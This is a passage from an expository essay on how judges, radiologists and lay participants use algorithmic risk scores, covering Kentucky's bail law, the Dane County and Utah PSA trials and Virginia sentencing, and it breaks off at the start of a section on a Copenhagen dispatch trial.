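In most real cases, the score overlaps only in part with the evidence the judge already has. The right multiplier for the odds is then the score's likelihood ratio among people who share that evidence. Suppose that, among defendants who have missed hearings, 80% of those who would miss court again have a high score, compared with 40% of those who would appear. A high score then doubles the odds that such a defendant will miss court again, which raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

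A judge can avoid most of this arithmetic by starting from a calibrated score and adjusting it only for facts outside its inputs. That requires knowing the inputs. The PSA's nine are public and fit on one page, but a nurse can hardly keep track of the 97 in eCARTv5. Even when the list is short, a fact outside it, such as a lost job, may repeat much of the information already in the score from the criminal record.

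### Double counting by laypeople and radiologists

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found signs of double counting among 554 online workers in the United States. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released, and estimated how likely each was to have missed court or been arrested again. Some also saw a risk score that the researchers had built from five facts already in the profile: age, type of offence, and numbers of past arrests, convictions and missed hearings. The profile also included race and sex.

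Participants who saw the score tended to predict a higher risk than the score when the defendant was young, had a violent charge, or had a longer record of arrests, convictions or missed hearings. The score already included all of these facts. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score, so on the whole their adjustments were wrong, though they could have been right if the algorithm had given these facts too little weight.

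Radiologists are a more interesting case because they are experts and can learn information about a patient that the algorithm lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

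The patient's history improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists therefore had useful private information but combined it poorly with the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Independence is a poor assumption when the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image.

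These errors can cancel in one case and not in another. Suppose a disease has a prior risk of 20%, and the AI's warning has a likelihood ratio of 16 on its own. A radiologist who underweights the AI treats the ratio as 4. In the first patient, the radiologist has already seen a shadow that raises the odds fourfold. The AI's warning rests partly on the same shadow, so it should multiply the odds by only another 4, and the radiologist reaches the correct risk of 80% by luck. In the second patient, the radiologist has seen nothing, and the AI has picked up a faint sign. The risk should again be 80%, but the radiologist stops at 50%, and so underuses the warning in the patient for whom it adds the most information.

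Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. The experiment measured how radiologists assessed images, not what later happened to patients. Nobody can list the facts the algorithm used from those images, whereas a judge with the PSA's points table could at least check which parts of the criminal record are already in the score.

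### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

A recommendation can change a decision even if it gives the judge no new information about the defendant. The Kentucky law of June 2011 made it possible to test this, because it added recommendations without changing how risk was calculated. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

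Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer called a judge and described the person and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Before the law took effect, the officer could mention the risk level but didn't have to. Afterwards, the officer had to report both the risk level and the recommendation. A judge who wanted to override the recommendation had to give a reason, but a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough.

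Albright sets out what should happen under two theories. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction, the law should have changed nothing, since judges could already learn the risk level. The other theory is that a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. In her model, a judge requires money when

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance that money bail leads to jail × cost of jailing.

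Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge expects 10 units of blame if it happens. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a harm of 3 units. The expected blame is 2 and the expected harm from jail is 1.5, so the judge requires money bail. A lenient recommendation lets the judge point to the legislature if misconduct occurs. If that reduces the blame to 6 units, the expected blame falls to 1.2 and the judge doesn't require money bail, although the risk of misconduct is still 20%.

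The data cover more than 130,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Albright left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the mix of those cases would have changed. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail, meaning release without having to post money, rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

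That increase of about half overstates the effect of the recommendation, because some judges may have started hearing the risk level only when the law required it. Albright therefore looked at defendants close to the lines between risk levels. The table gives the estimated increase, in percentage points, in the rate of lenient bail for defendants just on the lower-risk side of each line.

| Line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
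|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Before the law, defendants just below the high-risk line already did better than those just above it. They had a milder label, and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, they also had a recommendation in their favour, and the gap between the two groups grew by 6.2 points.

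The line between low and moderate risk shows how much of this growth might come from the labels, because defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation and only the label differed. The jump at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. New attention to labels in the other 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points of growth, which leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Only 16% of defendants just above the line where the recommendation changes received lenient bail, so the recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely in these marginal cases. Earlier accounts, including McKay's, give 50%, which Albright has since revised.

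A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so a judge hardly needed a label to see that they were low risk. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The evidence that the recommendation had its own effect is strong, although the data cover less than three months before the law, so estimates for that period are noisy. The evidence that it worked by protecting judges from blame is weaker. The data would show the same pattern if judges followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set policy, or because following it saved them from having to give a reason.

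Other changes in official advice have had similar effects. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that arithmetic mistakes in the sentences recommended under sentencing guidelines changed the sentences judges imposed. She also describes Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities stopped recommending release, though the risk predictions changed at the same time.

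### Different responses for Black and white defendants

In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) also compared Black and white defendants. Before the law took effect, 30% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap appeared even between people with identical risk scores.

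If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the response was about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less protection from political criticism, but differences in experience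 or in the competitiveness of local elections could also play a role. The April 2025 version of the paper leaves out this analysis, so the figures are provisional.

The Kentucky law gave every defendant with a given score the same recommendation and still produced a racial gap, because some judges followed the recommendations more readily than others. A court that checks only the scores and the table of recommendations for bias would miss this.

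### The cost of going against a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) developed a more general model in which a recommendation changes the decision maker's preferences as well as their beliefs. The decision maker treats the recommended action as a default, and a mistake is worse for them if they departed from the recommendation than if they followed it. This may be because of outside scrutiny, or because people feel losses more keenly when they could have avoided them by following advice.

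The cut-off rule *F* / (*F* + *M*) shows the effect. Let Δ be the extra cost of a mistake that goes against the recommendation. If the recommendation is to release, a needless detention costs *F* + Δ, and the cut-off for detention becomes

(*F* + Δ) / (*F* + Δ + *M*).

If the recommendation is to detain, a missed hearing after release costs *M* + Δ, and the cut-off becomes

*F* / (*F* + *M* + Δ).

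With *F* = 1, *M* = 4 and Δ = 1, a judge who would detain at a risk of 20% without a recommendation raises that threshold to 33% when the recommendation is to release, and lowers it to 17% when the recommendation is to detain.

In bail, nobody can see that a particular detention was needless, so a judge has little reason to fear blame for one. In Albright's model, a lenient recommendation instead reduces *M*, the harm a visible failure does to the judge. Halving *M* from 4 to 2 also moves the cut-off from 20% to 33%, so the two models can predict the same decisions.

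Whether this shift is desirable depends on what was wrong with the judge's original cut-off. McKay points out that judges, lenders and clinicians risk blame mainly when they are lenient and something goes wrong, which may make them harsher than is good for the public. A lenient recommendation can offset that pressure, but it also discourages judges from using information that only they have. Suppose the algorithm recommends release, but the judge has just heard about a new threat and correctly estimates the risk at 30%. The judge would have kept the defendant in jail under the original cut-off of 20%, but releases the defendant under the new cut-off of 33% despite the threat. For this reason, McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm withhold its recommendation in some cases.

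People who depart from harsh advice can also be blamed. Albright cites Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime. Critics noted that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. She also quotes a school therapist on software that flags patients as high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?"

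In research published in 2024 that drew on interviews with judges, the sociologist Sino Esthappan found that judges used pretrial scores selectively and with their reputations in mind. They welcomed a score when it helped them get through minor cases quickly or defend an unpopular decision. They were more willing to set it aside in cases, such as those involving violent offences, where they thought it understated the danger. If judges use scores this way, they may cite a score as the reason for decisions they would have made anyway, and a court's written reasons will then exaggerate the score's influence.

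### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead to an error of omission, such as a nurse overlooking a patient's decline because no alert has sounded, or an error of commission, such as a judge detaining someone on a score that the file shows to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's and may stop using a good tool after seeing it fail. A profession can suffer from both. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, said in a Radiological Society of North America press release (RSNA, 2025) that his field was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

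Green and Chen measured how much their 554 participants trusted the score. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the mean squared error over all predictions, so a perfect forecaster would have an accuracy of 1. The false positive rate uses a cut-off of 50%.

| | Participants without the score | Participants with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

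The score improved participants' predictions, but they would have done better to copy it. On average, their predictions were about 61% of the way from those people made without the score to the score's own. Only 24% of participants predicted more accurately than the score over their 25 cases. The more confident participants were in their own predictions, the worse they did, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

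Apart from race and sex, these participants had only the information the algorithm used, so any departure from its score was likely to look like a mistake. Unlike the child-abuse hotline workers, they had nothing to check a score against. The experiment therefore can't show that judges or doctors who have information the algorithm lacks should change their own estimates to match the score.

Participants also used the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the average prediction of unaided participants, those who saw it moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the score was lower, they moved about 60% of the way for both groups. They also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

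Double counting explains part of this. Black defendants in the data had more past arrests, convictions and missed hearings on average, so participants who counted these facts again raised the estimates for Black defendants more often. After the researchers controlled for such facts, the defendant's race did not predict whether participants departed from the score, but it still predicted how much a high score raised their estimates. Removing race from an algorithm's inputs would not prevent either problem.

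In a larger experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether presenting the score differently would help. They recruited 1,156 people to predict outcomes for defendants and 732 to predict loan defaults. Each person judged 40 cases. Some saw no score, and the rest saw it in one of five ways, three of which are in the table. The gain measures participants' accuracy on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of unaided people and 100% is that of the score. The racial gap covers cases where the score was higher than people's unaided estimate. It compares how far predictions rose towards the score, as a fraction of the whole distance, and gives the difference in that fraction between Black and white defendants.

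| What participants saw | Gain, bail | Gain, loans | Racial gap, bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 46% | 68% | 0.38 |
| The score, after making their own prediction | 60% | 82% | 0.07 |
| The score, then what really happened | 1% | 33% | 0.38 |

Asking people to make their own prediction before seeing each case's score produced the best results. It seems to have worked partly as training, because even these initial predictions were better than those of people who never saw a score. A court could do the same with little effort by having judges write down a provisional decision before they open the report.

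Telling people what happened to each defendant made their predictions worse. After the first case, they predicted 0% or 100% much more often, as if a good forecast had to be a yes or a no. They matched the score in 43% of first bail cases but only about 26% of later ones. The same problem could arise if courts told judges how the people they released behaved, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. A yearly summary might avoid it, because it would report rates rather than single outcomes.

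Another version of the experiment listed the facts that had raised or lowered each score. The researchers hoped the list might stop people from counting those facts twice, but it did not make predictions more accurate than showing the score alone. In bail, participants who received these explanations relied less on the score when it was more accurate.

The participants were not judges, and their answers did not send anyone to jail. Green and Chen do cite research with a similar result from Broward County, Florida, where judges penalised Black defendants more heavily than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category. In Kentucky, by contrast, most of the racial gap came from differences between judges, which an experiment with one pool of participants would not reveal.

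### Why American judges override more than Spanish officials

American judges often override pretrial tools. In Kentucky, they still required money bail or ordered detention in about half of low- and moderate-risk cases after the law recommended against both. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges rejected 54% of recommendations to detain. Green and Chen cite similar resistance to recommendations for release in Virginia, Cook County, Illinois, and two California counties.

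Published figures from Spain are very different. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending, and have reportedly disagreed with it in only about 3% of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the software's risk level in about 95% of cases.

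An override rate depends heavily on where officials set the cut-off, so these figures alone do not establish aversion in America or automation bias in Spain. Kentucky's legislature recommended lenient bail for 90% of defendants when judges had been granting it to about a third of them. According to Albright, a cut-off that matched the judges' existing habits would have been 4 points rather than 14. Frequent overrides were therefore almost certain, whatever judges thought of algorithms. Conversely, staff will rarely override a tool that recommends what they already do, even if they pay no attention to it.

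The users' positions also differ. A Kentucky judge is elected and can override the tool with two words on the telephone. Spanish police officers and prison staff work for the administration that adopted the tool, and may find it harder to justify departing from it. VioGén's rules also allowed officers to raise a risk level but not to lower it.

The most important difference may be who supplies the inputs. The PSA uses court records, and a judge who knows something else can act on it only by overriding the score. In Spain, officers answer VioGén's questions after hearing the woman's account, and prison staff who know the prisoner fill in the items for RisCanvi. The score already reflects much of their private information, so they have less reason to disagree with it. They can also influence the score without overriding it. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may resolve a doubtful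 answer in the way that raises her score, and the records will then show that the officer agreed with the software.

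## Trials and natural experiments with judges

The online workers in the prediction experiments did not decide real cases. To learn how a score affects decisions in court, researchers need to compare judges' decisions in real cases with and without the score. Courts in Wisconsin and Utah agreed to trials that made this comparison. In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers studied how judges' decisions changed after each state introduced scores.

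### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered criminal cases in the order they arrived. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them if the case number was even, and the judge decided without the PSA if it was odd. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, call it the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges, although researchers in New York and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

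The judge could release a defendant on a signature bond, the local name for a written promise to return, or require cash bail. The hearings were live, so the judge had private information. A police affidavit described the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes explained how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had work or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

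The published results use interim data on about 40% of the enrolled cases and cover 1,891 people at their first hearing in the trial. The table gives the counts from the first release of the data.

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

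A false negative in this trial is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. The table shows that these fell by 1.1 percentage points when the judge had the PSA. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have avoided arrest on a signature bond. Nobody can count these directly, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the change, as in the earlier example of judges with and without a recommendation. The share of people who got a signature bond and avoided arrest rose by 0.7 points, so false positives must have fallen by the same amount, apart from chance. Together, the two changes mean about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases.

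Chance could easily explain a difference of this size. The 95% range for this simple comparison runs from about 9 fewer errors per 100 cases to about 5 more. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the data and found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or by sex or race. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect on the judge's accuracy, but not a moderate one. A trial of this size could miss a reduction of five errors per 100 cases, which would be valuable to a court.

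The first analysis suggested that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, with little effect on racial differences. In the raw counts, the share of women who received cash bail fell from 21% to 16%. All of that drop came from non-white women, among whom cash bail fell from 17 of 81 cases to 6 of 73. With so few cases and so many groups to compare, the evidence for different effects on men and women is weak.

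### How far the judge followed the PSA

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the PSA's recommendations in this trial followed them 70% of the time. That is the rate at which the judge agreed with recommendations that staff had calculated but withheld. An earlier draft of the 2025 paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts for both groups.

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
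|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

Most of the agreement between the judge and the PSA would have occurred without showing the judge the recommendation, because both use the criminal record. Showing it increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. Without comparison cases in which the judge did not see the PSA, the court might credit the tool with the full 76% agreement rate.

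The PSA influenced the judge, who overrode its recommendations less often in both directions. The judge required cash bail from some people who would otherwise have avoided it and released others who would otherwise have had to pay. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail stayed at about 25%.

### What the PSA would have done alone

No defendant in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone, but the data still put limits on how well it could have done. Following the PSA alone would have changed the decision in 284 of the 943 cases in which the judge did not see it. It would have switched 195 people from signature bonds to cash bail and 89 from cash bail to signature bonds.

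The researchers know what happened to the 195. If two thirds of them, 130 people, had no new arrest, the PSA would have added 130 needless cash bails. It would have removed at most 89, and only if none of the 89 people it would have released had a new arrest. The PSA would therefore have imposed at least 41 more needless bails than the judge did.

The comparison of false negatives is less clear. In the example, the PSA would have required cash bail from the 65 people who were arrested after the judge released them. But any number of the 89 people it would have released might have been arrested, so it could have had anywhere from 65 fewer false negatives than the judge to 24 more.

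Ben-Michael and colleagues used both groups of cases to narrow the limits and found the same pattern in the real outcomes. The PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, the PSA would also have made more errors in total.

Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. If a needless cash bail is *w* times as bad as a release followed by an arrest, the judge in the example is certain to have done better when 41*w* is greater than 65, or when *w* is above about 1.6. In the actual data, Ben-Michael and colleagues could be confident that the judge did better across all defendants when *w* was at least 1.78. Below that, the evidence was inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01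 to 100.

The paper's summary that algorithms classify worse than the judge is therefore too broad when the outcome is a new arrest. Someone who thinks a release followed by an arrest is at least as bad as needless bail cannot tell from these results whether the algorithms or the judge did better. The evidence against the PSA is stronger for missed court dates and violent arrests. For both, according to the 2024 draft, the PSA alone would have made significantly more total errors than the judge.

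The researchers also asked Llama3, an open-source language model that newer systems now outperform, to choose between bail and release using the PSA's inputs. It would have required needless cash bail much more often than the judge did. Because the model received only those inputs, the test did not measure how it would use an affidavit or the lawyers' arguments.

Finally, the researchers searched for a rule about when the court should show the judge the PSA. The best simple rule was to show it only when the defendant had fairly high scores and a violence flag. This would reduce errors by about one per 100 cases compared with never showing the PSA.

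### Utah judges and the paper file

The Utah trial is larger, covering 9,855 people in four counties, each at their first arrest during the study. Imai and colleagues randomised by defendant, so someone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges there decided from the written file, without a hearing. The trial left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

In this trial, judges released 18.3% of defendants on their own recognizance without the PSA and 23.6% with it, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Almost all of the increase came from cases where the PSA recommended release.

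Judges still rejected most of the PSA's release recommendations. Among people the PSA recommended releasing, judges required cash bail for about 80% without the PSA and 72% with it. The paper reports lower figures, 52.7% and 46.1%, because it gives these decisions as a share of all cases. Among people the PSA did not recommend releasing, judges released about 15% without the PSA and 16% with it. The paper's figure of about 5% for these releases is also a share of all cases.

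The tool was about equally strict in both places, but the judges were not.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Information besides the PSA | File and live hearing | File only |
| PSA did not recommend simple release | 36% | 35% |
| Judge did not grant simple release, PSA withheld | 25% | 82% |
| Judge did not grant simple release, PSA shown | 26% | 76% |

In the table, simple release means a signature bond in Dane County and release on own recognizance in Utah. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and far more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. One possible reason is that Utah judges had only a police officer's account of the arrest and knew that a later hearing could change the decision, so they may have been more cautious.

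### Weighing bail against new arrests

In Utah, about 16.2% of defendants in the group without the PSA were arrested or cited for a jailable offence within two years, compared with 17.1% in the group with it. For every 1,000 defendants, giving judges the PSA led to about 53 more releases without cash bail and about eight more people with a new arrest. The estimate for arrests is uncertain, with a 95% range from six fewer people to 23 more.

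Suppose requiring cash bail from one person does *c* times as much harm as one person's new arrest. On the central estimate, the PSA was worth having if 53*c* is greater than 8, which means *c* is above about 0.15. If the true number of extra people arrested was 23, *c* would have to exceed 0.43. If arrests did not rise, the PSA was an improvement for anyone who thinks cash bail does some harm.

This calculation treats every cash bail as equally harmful. Imai and colleagues also consider whether the bail achieved anything. Suppose two defendants post cash bail and neither is arrested. Without it, one would have been arrested and the other would not. An evaluator may regard the first bail as a success and the second as a mistake, even though the visible results are the same.

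To distinguish these cases statistically, researchers must estimate what would have happened under the decision the judge did not make. This is usually difficult because judges act on variables that researchers do not observe. In Utah, the researchers obtained the charges, criminal records and officers' affidavits, and believe they saw everything the judges saw. If so, judges had no relevant information that distinguished defendants with equivalent files. When two such defendants received different decisions, the outcome for one can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other under the opposite decision.

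The affidavits were prose, so the researchers first converted them into numbers. They prompted a language model to repeat each affidavit and extracted the numbers that represented the text inside the model. A second neural network then reduced these numbers to a smaller set of features that helped predict both the judge's decision and a later arrest. The researchers adjusted for these features along with criminal record, age, sex and race.

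This allows a better comparison than most court data, but the comparison still depends on the features preserving everything relevant in the affidavit. Judges may also have known something outside the file, as when a judge in a small county might recognise a defendant's name from an earlier case.

Imai and colleagues repeated the evaluation with many values for the harm of cash bail, the harm of an arrest, and the regret attached to a decision when the alternative would have avoided an arrest. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often the PSA improved decisions. Adding some regret also generally increased the PSA's measured benefit, because regret penalises needless bail. The benefit faded at higher levels of regret, which also penalises releasing someone whom bail would have kept from being arrested. They propose triage scores based on the same reasoning, which would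 account for the likely result of each decision.

### How a trial can affect the judge

In both trials, the same judges decided some cases with the PSA and others without it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this may change how a judge uses the tool. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently may disregard a score that is missing from half the cases, but might rely on it more if it came with every file.

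Their simplest model makes a judge's willingness to follow the tool depend on how often the judge has seen it. When the recommendation differs from what the judge would otherwise do, the chance of following it is

*b* + *a* × share of past cases with the recommendation,

where *b* is the judge's starting willingness and *a* is the effect of exposure. Let *b* be 0.2 and *a* be 0.4. A judge who receives recommendations in half the cases follows 40% of those that conflict with the judge's own view, while one who always receives them follows 60%. If the tool would release 30% of defendants whom the judge would otherwise detain, and never the reverse, the trial measures an increase in releases of 12 percentage points. Full use would produce 18.

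A trial that shows the score in half the cases could instead exaggerate its effect under full use. A judge may be able to act on only so many warnings of high risk, and may pay less attention to each as they become more frequent. A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may also lose trust in it, so the result may depend partly on the accuracy of the version the researchers chose to test.

The Dane County researchers tested whether one case's assignment affected the judge's decisions in later cases and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not have detected the problem they describe. The test reshuffles the order of cases with and without the PSA but keeps the share with the PSA at half. After enough cases, the judge has seen the PSA in about half of them whatever the order, so there is little variation for the test to detect.

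Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County data. In one simulation, they compared a pair of judges who each saw the score half the time with a pair in which one judge always saw it and the other never did. The estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The researchers wrote the simulated judges' rules, so the results show how large the problem could be, but not that the real judge behaved this way.

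The increases in agreement in Dane County and in releases in Utah show that judges responded to the PSA during the trials. It is uncertain whether they would have responded more or less if they had always had it. A judge who sees enough scores may also learn which records the PSA treats as risky and apply that knowledge to cases without a score, which would make the two groups look more alike.

A better trial would give some judges the score in every case and others in none, so that researchers could also see the effect of regular use. It would need many judges, because otherwise a difference between the groups might only reflect which judges happened to be in each. According to Raji and Liu, only one judge took part in the Dane County trial.

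### Kentucky and Virginia over time

When a state gives scores to all its judges, researchers can observe regular use over several years. But they have no randomly chosen cases without the score, so they must rely on other comparisons, such as outcomes before and after the change.

In a 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases, the economist Megan Stevenson examined the effects of Kentucky's 2011 bail law. Judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Much of the change disappeared as judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased somewhat.

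Stevenson's results are compatible with Albright's finding that lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common. Some of the people who no longer had to post money could have paid and gone home anyway, so the law changed only the terms of their release. Albright's data also end in June 2013, two years after the law took effect, so the change had less time to fade.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to help judges identify people convicted of less serious crimes whom they could safely keep out of prison. In a study published in 2024, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but there was no clear fall in reoffending. As in Kentucky, the score's influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this decline as evidence against the fear that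 judges will rely too heavily on algorithms.

Judges in Virginia often departed from the score, and a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when. They tended to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are thought less blameworthy. The score did not take blameworthiness into account, so the leniency need not mean that judges misjudged the risk. Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias.

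Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep people out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Their estimate of that increase may be too low, because they assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

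### Evidence from many courts

Averages across courts still carry the problems of the individual studies. In 2019 Jodi Viljoen and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 22 studies of what happened when risk assessment tools came into use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If 40% of people would be incarcerated without a tool, the first ratio implies about 30% with one. If 30% would reoffend without a tool, the second implies about 27% with one.

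The tools may not have caused these results. Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court often adopts a risk score as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, perhaps alongside new supervision or a change in the law. If incarceration then falls, some of the difference between the years before and after may be due to the other reforms. More studies of this kind would make the average more precise but would not remove this bias.

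The evidence on race has similar weaknesses. Lawson and colleagues' 2024 review of 21 articles found little sign that the tools worsened racial disparities, but few of the studies were of high quality.

### Why judges win some comparisons and lose others

The Dane County judge imposed fewer needless cash bails than the PSA would have, but 90% of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than their city's algorithm. Much of this difference could come from how the researchers compared judges with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations as they stood, which were for cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%.

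An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more errors if its cut-off is too strict. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested if released without cash bail. The judge requires bail from 250 defendants, and the algorithm's official recommendation is to require it from 360.

| | Judge | Tool, same number of bails | Tool, official cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 | 360 |
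| Needless cash bail | 150 | 140 | 215 |
| Released and arrested | 200 | 190 | 155 |
| **Total errors** | 350 | 330 | 370 |

When the judge and the tool require bail from the same number of people, the tool makes 20 fewer errors than the judge. With its official cut-off, the tool makes 20 more errors than the judge and requires bail from 65 more people who did not need it. Which of them does better therefore depends on the cut-off. The Dane County result is good evidence that the county should not have automated its existing recommendations, but much weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling who was risky.

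About a tenth of the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the algorithm, so it would not be surprising if the single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, did too. That judge also heard from lawyers in a live hearing, while the city's judges mostly decided from a written report. If the hearing provided useful information the algorithm lacked, the Dane County judge had a better chance of beating a score. The trial cannot confirm this because it did not vary what the judge heard.

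The tools and outcomes also differed. The mid-Atlantic city used its own points system, not the PSA. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a machine-learning algorithm on New York data and mainly predicted missed court dates, whereas the main Dane County results concern new arrests. More advanced technology probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since the city's simple points system also did better than most of its judges.

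The mid-Atlantic and New York studies compared judges with an algorithm acting alone. The Dane County trial gave judges a score they could ignore, which is closer to what courts do. Its main result showed no clear improvement.

More trials could show how much these results depend on local judges. The Utah experiment was one of a series with similar designs, but Imai and colleagues' 2026 paper reports results only for Utah. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, partly funded the research. Because the PSA calculates its scores the same way at every site, differences between sites would have to come from the defendants, the judges and hearings, or the table that turns scores into recommendations. A county could change its table without collecting new data about defendants.

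## Trials and deployments in hospitals

An emergency dispatcher hears live evidence, as the Dane County judge did, but has only a minute or two to act on it. When a caller reports that someone has collapsed, the dispatcher must decide whether the person's heart has stopped pumping blood (cardiac arrest). If it has, the dispatcher can tell the caller how to give chest compressions (CPR) while an ambulance is coming. If the dispatcher doesn't recognise the arrest, the patient may go without CPR in the minutes when it would help most.

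### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency call centre tested software that transcribed callers' speech and every second recalculated the chance of a cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared the software with the centre's dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, on 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. A national registry confirmed 1,110 cardiac arrests among these calls, excluding those that ambulance crews witnessed.

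| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
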